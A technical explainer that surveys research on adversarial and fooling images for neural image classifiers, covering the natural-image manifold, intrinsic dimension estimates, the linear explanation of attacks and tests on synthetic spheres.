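# Adversarial images, the natural-image manifold and the limits of pretrained vision networks

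## Pixel space, natural images and what a network is trained on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all good classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. The networks do very well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the weights can alter a photograph so slightly that people still see the same thing in it while the network assigns it to a wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial image. Networks trained on photographs also often do badly on other kinds of picture, such as drawings or medical scans.

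One long-standing explanation for both failures is that photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and training determines a network's behaviour only on that part, leaving its output elsewhere more or less accidental. Judging this explanation requires knowing what that part looks like, how researchers measure it, and how far from it an adversarial image lies.

### An image as a point

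A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Treating those numbers as coordinates makes the image one point in a space with 3,072 axes, called pixel space. The number of axes is the space's ambient dimension. Each value can take 256 levels, which gives 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images of this size. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, have 150,528 coordinates each at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels.

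Almost every point in pixel space looks like television static. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated how few of these points are natural images (ordinary photographs) in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network on ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and converted to greyscale, to output the probability of any given image. Specifying an image took 4.2 bits per pixel on average, compared with 8 bits for a free choice among 256 grey levels. This implies about 10^5,180 natural images among 10^9,860 possible ones. The figure can't be checked directly, but two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images assigned nearly the same probabilities. This agreement rules out a fluke of the sample, but not an error that both networks share.

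Natural images make up a tiny fraction of pixel space, but there are still far too many of them for any training set to cover. We therefore need to explain how networks learn anything useful from 50,000 examples.

### The manifold hypothesis

The usual explanation is the manifold hypothesis, according to which natural images lie on or near a thin, curved region of pixel space that has far fewer dimensions than pixel space itself. A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when viewed closely enough. The surface of a globe, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension of the image region is the number of independent ways in which the images can vary.

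*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, an artificial set of 64 by 64 grey pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart. For each shape, only the size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position change. Every picture has 4,096 coordinates, but the pictures of one shape form a four-dimensional sheet. This sheet closes into a loop along the orientation axis because a full turn brings back the same picture.

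No such list of factors exists for photographs, and the case for the hypothesis there is more indirect. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two observations from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The first is that small transformations, such as a change of contrast or brightness, turn any photograph into a close neighbour. The second is that randomly chosen pixels almost never form a picture. A change of lighting is therefore on-manifold, because it turns one natural image into another, while adding a little static is off-manifold.

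Neither observation shows that the region is a manifold in the strict sense. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is misnamed, because being low-dimensional and being a manifold are different properties. The letter Y, for example, is one-dimensional but is not a manifold because of its junction, while a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) includes a similar disclaimer about loose use of the word. Most people in the field use it to mean something weaker, a thin region roughly like a surface.

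Experiments by Pope and colleagues support the idea that the thinness of the natural-image manifold makes learning feasible. They made images of two dog breeds with a generative network, which turns a short list of random numbers into a picture. They capped the images' intrinsic dimension at 16, 32, 64 or 128 by fixing most of the random numbers at zero. In this set-up, classifiers needed more training images to reach a given error as the cap rose. When the researchers instead held the cap at 128 and raised the ambient dimension by enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, the number of training images needed hardly changed.

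### Counting dimensions from neighbour distances

Nobody can set the dimension of real photographs by hand, so it has to be estimated from the data. The most common methods use distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, the volume within a radius r of a point grows as r^d. When d is high, nearly all of that volume is close to the outer edge, so the point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance from it.

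Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into an estimator called TwoNN, for "two nearest neighbours". Let r1 and r2 be the distances from one image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r2/r1. Suppose the data have roughly even density around that image. The volume of the ball out to the first neighbour is proportional to r1^d, and the volume of the shell between the two neighbours to r2^d − r1^d. Under even density these volumes are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. Their ratio, shell over ball, is R = μ^d − 1, and the probability that such a ratio falls below R is R/(1 + R). Substituting gives the share of points whose neighbour ratio is at most μ:

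F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The method is attractive because the result does not depend on the density. Half of all points should have a ratio below 2^(1/d), a median of about 1.41 for d = 2, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.017 for d = 40. Distinguishing between high dimensions therefore requires distinguishing between numbers very close to 1.

One applies the formula by computing μ for every image, sorting the values, plotting −log(1 − F) against log μ and fitting a straight line through the origin, whose slope is d. Facco and colleagues left out the 10% of points with the largest μ because they can distort the fit. Their estimate was 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It was 3.5 for several hundred pictures of a sculpted face, which vary in two directions of pose and one of lighting, and 13.4 for handwritten 2s from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of digits. A related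 method, maximum likelihood, averages over the distances to k neighbours instead of using only two.

Both methods respond to any variation at the distance of the nearest neighbours, which may include noise. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) filmed scale-model landscapes at six light levels, with the frames aligned pixel by pixel. TwoNN gave a dimension of about 3 for the well-lit frames, and the estimates rose to between 31 and 36 for the darkest. The scenes were identical, so the extra dimensions came from noise in the dark frames.

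### What the estimates are worth

Pope and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to whole collections. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, analysed single classes, such as CIFAR-10 birds or ImageNet koalas. They ran TwoNN and four versions of a method that uses the angles between neighbours as well as the distances, and compares the result with simulated data of known dimension. The 2021 figures are in the third column of the table and the 2026 figures are in the last two.

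| Images | Ambient dimension | Maximum likelihood, whole set | TwoNN, single classes | Calibrated with angles, single classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 12–15 | 14–20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 26 | 16–34 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 31–36 | 21–59 |

Control experiments by Pope and colleagues suggest that their method underestimates high dimensions, so ImageNet photographs may vary in more than the estimated forty or so ways. On 10,000 generated pictures of a basenji, the estimate followed the number of free random inputs fairly well up to 16, then flattened, ending near 30 whether 64 or 128 inputs varied. The number of inputs is only an upper bound on the true dimension, so the error may be smaller than the gap between 30 and 128. They also added noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a dimension of at least 256, but the estimates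 were between 20 and 28.

TwoNN and maximum likelihood underestimate high dimensions because they have too little data. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far apart, so the assumption of even density between them breaks down. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the shortfall of both methods grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, measured an average TwoNN error of about 80 on a test shape with 128 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the estimates rise through the early layers of trained networks, although the true dimension can't. The layers of ordinary networks can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, and such a map can't raise the dimension of the data passing through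 it. The estimates therefore can't be following the true dimension in those layers, even up to a constant bias.

Other methods give different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports results from eight methods on the same 6,742 handwritten 1s. Seven of the estimates fall between 8 and 15, and the eighth is 85. Huang and colleagues note that a method by Stanczuk and colleagues, which uses diffusion models (generative networks that learn to remove noise), gives 66 to 152 dimensions per MNIST digit. Just normalising the contrast of the koala photographs raised one of Huang and colleagues' own estimates from 25 to 72.

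Apart from noise, the known errors of the neighbour methods mostly lower the estimate, so "a few dozen" is probably a lower bound. Even a region with several hundred dimensions would be thin in a space of 150,528, and the explanation of adversarial images doesn't depend on a more exact figure.

### One surface, several, or none

Assigning a single dimension to a whole image collection assumes that the images lie on a single surface. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argued that they lie on several separate surfaces, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. One can imagine bending any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but the way from a 2 to an 8 probably passes through shapes that are neither. They tested the idea with generative networks that map one connected cloud of random numbers continuously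 into pixel space, so each network's outputs also form one connected set. If the data lie on separate surfaces, training a separate generator for each class should beat training one generator of the same design on everything, with the same total amount of computation. On a standard measure of the mismatch between generated and real images, where lower is better, using separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 147 to 133 on CIFAR-10. The separate generators have more weights between them, but splitting the data into random groups made both scores worse, so the gain came from the classes and not from the extra weights. On CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, the separate generators did worse than the single one. Dimension estimates also varied widely from class to class in five of the six collections Brown and colleagues measured.

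Guth and colleagues measured the local dimension around single images and found far more variation. They added noise of variance t to an image, removed as much of it as an ideal denoiser can, and divided the remaining squared error by t. If the image lies on a flat sheet of d dimensions, the denoiser can remove the noise that points away from the sheet but cannot detect the noise along it. The remaining error is then d times t, and dividing by t gives d. Over a wide range of noise levels, they found images with nearly every local dimension from close to 0 to the full 4,096. The dimension was low around images of small objects on blank backgrounds and nearly full around images of dense texture, which means that almost any small change to a densely textured image gives another image about as probable.

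The same work is in tension with the idea of separate pieces. Lowering a photograph's contrast makes it more probable under its network, so one can fade any photograph to uniform grey and then bring up any other without passing through an improbable image. The two findings aren't quite contradictory. Separate generators would also do better if only narrow bridges connected the classes, so the test by Brown and colleagues can't show that the gaps are empty.

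*Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension at a chosen scale, as one plus the logarithm of the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the data. A set can therefore be full-dimensional at a small scale and still resemble a thin sheet at a larger one. This means that "off the manifold" means little without a specified distance. Adversarial attacks do have one, the size of the perturbation.

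### Training a classifier and attacking it

A CIFAR-10 classifier is a function with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, which a final step converts into class probabilities. Training starts from random weights. For each training image, the program computes a loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. It then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes, p is close to 1 on nearly all training images. The loss contains no term for any other point in pixel space. The network's outputs at those points depend on its design, its random starting weights and the indirect effects of fitting the training images. Engineers often add shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, which are also natural images.

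An attack uses the same calculus the other way round. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: 3,072 numbers, one for each brightness value. The simplest attack moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x L)

Here x is the original image and ∇x L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to x. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so thousands of changes too small to see all increase the loss. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

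The perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change an image. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each value, commonly to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, or about 3% of the brightness range. An L2 budget limits the straight-line distance in pixel space, often to 0.5 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times that limit.

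Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks within the budget. If a network gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and attacks succeed on 400 of those, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for that network and budget, because a better attack found later can only lower it.

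The budget also gives the missing distance. Noise with a typical size of 8/255 per pixel has a variance of about 0.001, which is within the range where Guth and colleagues found images of almost every local dimension. By their measure, most changes of that size would keep a densely textured photograph among the natural images but would move a picture of an object on a white background out of them. Their images were grey and 64 by 64, and their noise was random, so the result applies only loosely to attacks on CIFAR-10. Still, it casts doubt on describing all adversarial images as "on" the manifold, or all of them as "off" it.

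### Reusing a trained network

Training a network from scratch requires many labelled images, which are scarce for many tasks, especially medical ones. The usual remedy is to use a pretrained network, which has already learned from a large general collection such as ImageNet. Its last layer turns a list of internal numbers, called features, into class scores. ResNet-50, a widely used design, has 2,048 features.

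The two standard ways to adapt such a network are linear probing and fine-tuning. A linear probe keeps all the old weights fixed and trains one new final layer on the features. For ten new classes on top of ResNet-50, that layer has only 20,490 weights. Fine-tuning continues training every weight on the new images, so it can change the features themselves. The probe's performance measures what the existing features capture about the new kind of image. If the probe does badly and fine-tuning does well, the pretrained features were a poor match for the new images, and the network's design was not at fault.

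### Two claims

The geometrical explanation joins two claims that could be true or false independently of each other:

1. Adversarial images succeed because they lie outside the region of pixel space that training covered.
2. Pretrained networks fail on unnatural images, such as drawings and scans, for the same reason.

The claim about adversarial images concerns images a very short distance from a photograph. Random noise takes most photographs off the manifold just as surely as an attack of the same size, yet it seldom changes the label. So being off the manifold can't be enough to cause an error, and the claim is incomplete without an explanation of why particular directions off it are so harmful. The claim about pretrained networks concerns pictures that may be far from any photograph and that nobody has optimised to cause an error. That claim depends on whether features learned from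 photographs still pick out what matters in a drawing or a scan, and a network could fail that test for reasons unrelated to its weakness to attacks.

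## The first adversarial and fooling images, 2013 to 2018

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their attack searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Given an image x and a target label l, it looked for the shortest change r, in straight-line distance, for which the network assigns x + r to class l and all pixel values stay within the valid range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum instead:

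c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

Here the loss is computed for the target label instead of the correct one. The constant c sets how heavily the length of the change counts, and it was adjusted until the change was just long enough to make the network output the target label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) described a search for small changes to an image that make a network mislabel it. The search succeeded on every image tried, for networks trained on MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and YouTube stills. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled a set of randomly chosen photographs all as ostriches after alterations that typically changed a pixel value by 0.65% of the brightness range. On MNIST, changes of about 6% of the range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise as large as the whole range made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still got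 half of them right.

### Pockets in pixel space

A network that labeled 98% of new digits correctly still misclassified some image very close to every digit. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. They compared the set of these images to the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two numbers, but a number picked at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction. Similarly, adversarial images could lie near every photograph without a test set ever including one.

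A network's class scores change continuously with the pixels, so an image that scores higher for a wrong class than for the right one has at least a small ball of misclassified images around it. Adversarial images therefore can't be isolated points, but it was unclear how wide the pockets containing them were. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) pointed out that adversarial images would be much less worrying if they were isolated points or thin pockets than if they formed large regions.

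The 2013 work already contained evidence against narrow pockets. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, a separately trained network should have its pockets elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They made adversarial test digits against the first network and showed them to the second. Only 5.9% fooled it, compared with 2.4% for digits with random noise of about the same size. These adversarial changes were the smallest that worked on the first network, so the researchers scaled each one up, from a typical size of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1. The second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of the larger size still caused less than 3%. A third network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half as the first, got 98% of the scaled-up images wrong. When the researchers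 made scaled-up images against the second network and showed them to the first, its error was 27%.

The first network also misclassified every enlarged image. If the images had been in narrow pockets, many of the enlarged ones should have fallen outside them.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial images fool a network because a very large number of small effects add up, not because the images lie in rare pockets of the input space.

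Consider a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. Moving every value by the budget ε in the direction of its weight's sign, as in the one-step attack, raises the score by

ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute size of the weights. The budget per pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the number of terms in the sum keeps growing.

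A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If each weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, changes aligned with the weights shift the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. Changes with random signs typically shift it by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017. The aligned change has 55 times the effect, although both move every pixel value by the same amount. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 inputs, the aligned shift is about 47 and the random one about 0.12.

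Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes and is 95% confident in the right one, which corresponds to a score of 2.9. A shift of 0.96 against the right class lowers its confidence to 88%, while a shift of 47 makes it almost certain of the wrong class. The ImageNet figure of 47 overstates the effect somewhat, because the weights stay at 0.01 while the number of inputs grows 49-fold. Engineers normally give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs. If the weights shrink by a factor of √49, or 7, the aligned shift is 6.7, which still cuts the confidence in the right class from 95% to 2%.

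Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like weighted sums because designers choose parts that make training easy. The most common such part is the ReLU, which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If they are right, a single step along the signs of the gradient should be enough to fool a deep network. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, such a step fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of test digits. It fooled a deep network on 89.4%, and that network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. That budget would be large for photographs, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read the altered ones.

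The linear explanation also accounts for attacks that carry over between networks. Networks trained for the same task would all resemble the same linear classifier, so the same directions would harm all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits against a deep network and testing two simpler classifiers on them. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, its answer matched the deep network's 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an image's distance from stored points, the figure was 54.3%. Picking among the nine wrong classes at random would give about 11%. The linear classifier's higher agreement supports the explanation, although the RBF network's agreement was also high. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. A later explanation is that attacks carry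 over because of "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice.

### Objections to linearity

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputed the linear explanation and proposed one based on the angle of the boundary between classes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation more directly. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the paper computed exactly which pieces lie on the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, more than lines in random directions did. The paper concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

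A network made of many linear pieces is not strictly linear, but its output can still be nearly straight along a line that crosses hundreds of pieces if the slope changes little from one to the next. The success of one-step attacks suggests that the gradient at the original image often remains useful all the way to the misclassification.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the role of dimension separately in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks at each size. Attacks generally needed less distortion per pixel on the larger versions. On pictures of vegetable seeds, as the number of inputs rose 39-fold, the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of images fell about tenfold for one undefended network and thirtyfold for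 one adversarially trained network. Both reductions are smaller than the 39-fold reduction expected for a linear classifier whose weights shrink as described above.

Several theorems show that high dimension alone makes adversarial images unavoidable if each class is spread widely through pixel space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of boxes drawn around the images of each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as dimension rose, so the theorems are not useful for these images. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

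### How broad the regions are

If a network is roughly linear near an image, moving the image in any direction with a large enough component along the gradient will cause an error. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* to count how many mutually perpendicular directions work for a single image.

Suppose a full-budget step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed to cause an error. A step of the same length in another direction then works if its component along the gradient is at least one fifth of its length. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these components, as fractions of step length, add up to at most 1 over any set of mutually perpendicular directions. Each direction that works contributes at least 1/25, so at most 25 can work, and a set of 25 always exists if the space has enough dimensions.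 In general, if the gradient step raises the loss by k times the necessary amount, about k² mutually perpendicular directions can work.

For a small network trained on MNIST, whose images have 784 dimensions, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 adversarial directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. The space between the directions was adversarial too, since random combinations of them fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, had about 15 adversarial directions on average, and only two of these also fooled a second network.

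These experiments allowed large changes, up to a straight-line distance of 5. In a related experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the boundary was only 1.64 away on average in the attack direction. The boundaries of two separately trained networks were just 0.32 apart along that direction, so an attack that slightly overshoots the first boundary usually crosses the second too. Attacks don't always transfer, though. When Tramèr and colleagues added a two-pixel pattern to images of 3s and 7s that a quadratic classifier could use but a linear one couldn't, attacks on one classifier failed on the other.

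Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated this kind of measurement on CIFAR-10 with much smaller changes to the images. For each of 100 test images, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random combinations of these directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and for a normally trained network the changes were still not noticeable at the fiftieth. Occasionally the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them. The researchers conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial images are isolated.

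Fifty directions out of 3,072 are a small share, which is why random noise seldom points along them. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tested attackers that could change only some of the dimensions. With a budget set in straight-line distance, success depended on the budget multiplied by the square root of the share of dimensions available. An attacker limited to a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs about twice the budget to succeed as often. The linear explanation predicts the same rule for randomly chosen dimensions, because a random quarter of the dimensions contains about half the gradient's length.

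*Multi-attacks* (2023) found single changes that could be added to more than 100 ImageNet photographs and make a network assign each one to a different, freely chosen class. This is possible only if the space around a photograph contains a huge number of differently labelled regions. A simple model gives roughly one region for every way of assigning 1,000 classes to 100 images, or 10^300. The estimate is crude, but it doesn't conflict with the other measurements, since a space of 150,528 dimensions has room for a vast number of regions that each extend in many directions. Szegedy and colleagues were right that adversarial images are common near photographs and rare in random samples, but wrong to think that they occupy only tiny regions.

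### Fooling images

Each of these images is close to a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead produced what they called fooling images, which look like nothing in particular to people but which a network assigns to a class with high confidence.

Their main method was artificial evolution. A program stored the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran it through the network. If the altered image scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored one. One version started from static and altered pixels independently. Another evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tend to give symmetrical, repeating patterns. The researchers also tried following the gradient of a class's probability.

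On MNIST, evolution took fewer than 50 rounds to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, though it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Evolved patterns produced a median confidence of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, higher than the network's median of 60.3% on real ImageNet photographs.

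Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that training only requires a classifier to separate the classes from one another, so the region it gives to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. The patterns suggest that a network's output away from its training data is not accidental, although this explanation comes close to implying that it is. The networks were applying cues that work on photographs to images where those cues no longer indicate the object. The image for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. About a fifth of the patterns evolved against one ImageNet network received the same label from a network of a different design, compared with the one in a thousand expected by chance.

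Retraining helped on ImageNet but not on MNIST. The researchers added a "fooling image" class to the training data, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds on MNIST, the median confidence was still 99%. On ImageNet, one round cut it from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula as the fooling images into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the drawing method.

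Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise could fool MNIST networks without any search for fooling images. A deep network gave 98% of 10,000 noise samples more than 50% confidence for some digit, and its confidence on those mistakes averaged 93%. An RBF network made no such mistakes, because its confidence falls with distance from its stored points. They concluded that networks built from linear parts "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". However, about half of the noise values were negative, so the samples weren't valid images.

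### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this behaviour is built into ReLU networks. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight ray. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
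2. These regions are convex, so a straight ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. As there are finitely many, the ray eventually enters a last region and stays there.
3. In that region, the score of class k is α · (v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the region's weights for the class and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class at a steady rate.
4. The final step of the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. As the lead grows without limit, the leading class's probability approaches 1.

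For example, suppose there are ten classes and the leading class gains 0.1 on each of the others whenever α rises by 1. Ignoring the constants, its probability is 23% at α = 10, 94% at α = 50 and 99.96% at α = 100. The proof only requires that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, and identical weights are very unlikely in a trained network.

The result also requires scores that can grow without limit. Many newer networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size for each input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the result does not apply to such networks, because everything after that layer stays bounded. Batch normalisation, which uses fixed scales taken from the training data, gives no such protection. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees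 Stable Extrapolation* (2025) finds that a single layer-normalisation layer is enough to keep outputs stable far from the training data.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values have a maximum, so scaling soon takes an input outside the valid range, and this may happen long before the ray reaches its last region. They therefore tested what happens inside the range. The table gives the average confidence of normally trained networks on test images, on smoothed random noise, and on the same noise after an attack that could change each value by up to 0.3. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For unsmoothed noise, the last two columns give the median factor by which they had to scale it to reach 99.9% confidence, and the share of scaled images that still had over 95% confidence after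 they clipped the values back into the valid range.

| Training set | Test images | Noise | Attacked noise | Scaling factor | Confident after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 46% | 100% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98% | 72% | 100% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 83% | 100% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 61% | 100% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Valid images far from any photograph can therefore receive very high confidence, but this was measured on only four networks and doesn't follow from the theorem. The clipped images are also unusual, because at a scaling factor of 8.1 about 88% of their values are at the maximum. The theorem concerns confidence at great distances, so it can't explain why a tiny change to a photograph alters its label.

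For images within the valid pixel range, training can remove much of the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise, including the worst noise an attack could find nearby. For CIFAR-10, confidence on attacked noise fell from 100% to 11%, close to the minimum of 10%, and the error on test images didn't rise. Average confidence on adversarial images fell from 100% to 63%, although the training had included none. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, average confidence stayed at 76%.

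## Tests on data whose manifold is known exactly

No existing test can show whether an adversarial photograph has left the natural-image manifold, because nobody can write down which pixel grids belong to it. A faint pattern across a photograph may come from an attacker, a lens or compression software. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, add that even the correct label can be unclear. For example, one ImageNet picture shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. A generative network can approximate the manifold, but then nobody knows whether a successful attack exploited the classifier or a flaw in the generator.

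Three groups of researchers avoided these problems by generating their data with a formula or a program, so they knew exactly which points lay on the manifold and what label each should have. They could then confine an attack to the manifold. If adversarial images work only because they leave the manifold, a confined attack should fail.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a classifier to identify which of two spherical surfaces a point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The points have 500 coordinates and aren't images, but their manifold is known exactly, because a point belongs to the data if its distance from the centre is 1 or 1.3.

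The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Their attack moved a point in the direction that raised the loss, then rescaled it to its original distance from the centre, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. The point stayed on its sphere and so kept its correct label, but the attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

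A distance of 0.18 is less impressive given that the spheres are only 0.3 apart, so moving a point on the inner sphere that far straight outwards puts it in the other class. By contrast, an adversarial photograph is normally far closer to its original than to any photograph of another class.

A simpler network in the same study shows how errors can be so rare and still so near. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where

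α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the z's are the point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes, and the α's are coefficients that the network learns. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It is perfect, meaning that it classifies every point correctly, only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points, the network learned a perfect solution. With one million, most of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. The squared coordinates of a random point on the inner sphere are all small and add up to 1, so the sum is close to the average of the α's, and the errors in the coefficients cancel out. An attacker can push the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, where the other coefficients no longer offset it.

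### Why rare errors are close to every point

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the spheres must have errors near most points. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

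The reason is that a high-dimensional sphere has almost all its surface near the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, and hardly any points are far north or south. Errors that cover a given share of the sphere are, by a known theorem, farthest from the other points on average when they form a single round cap around a pole. A cap covering 1% of the surface ends about 11 degrees from the pole on an ordinary globe, but in 500 dimensions it reaches to within 6 degrees of the equator, and nearly all the other points are just beyond its edge.

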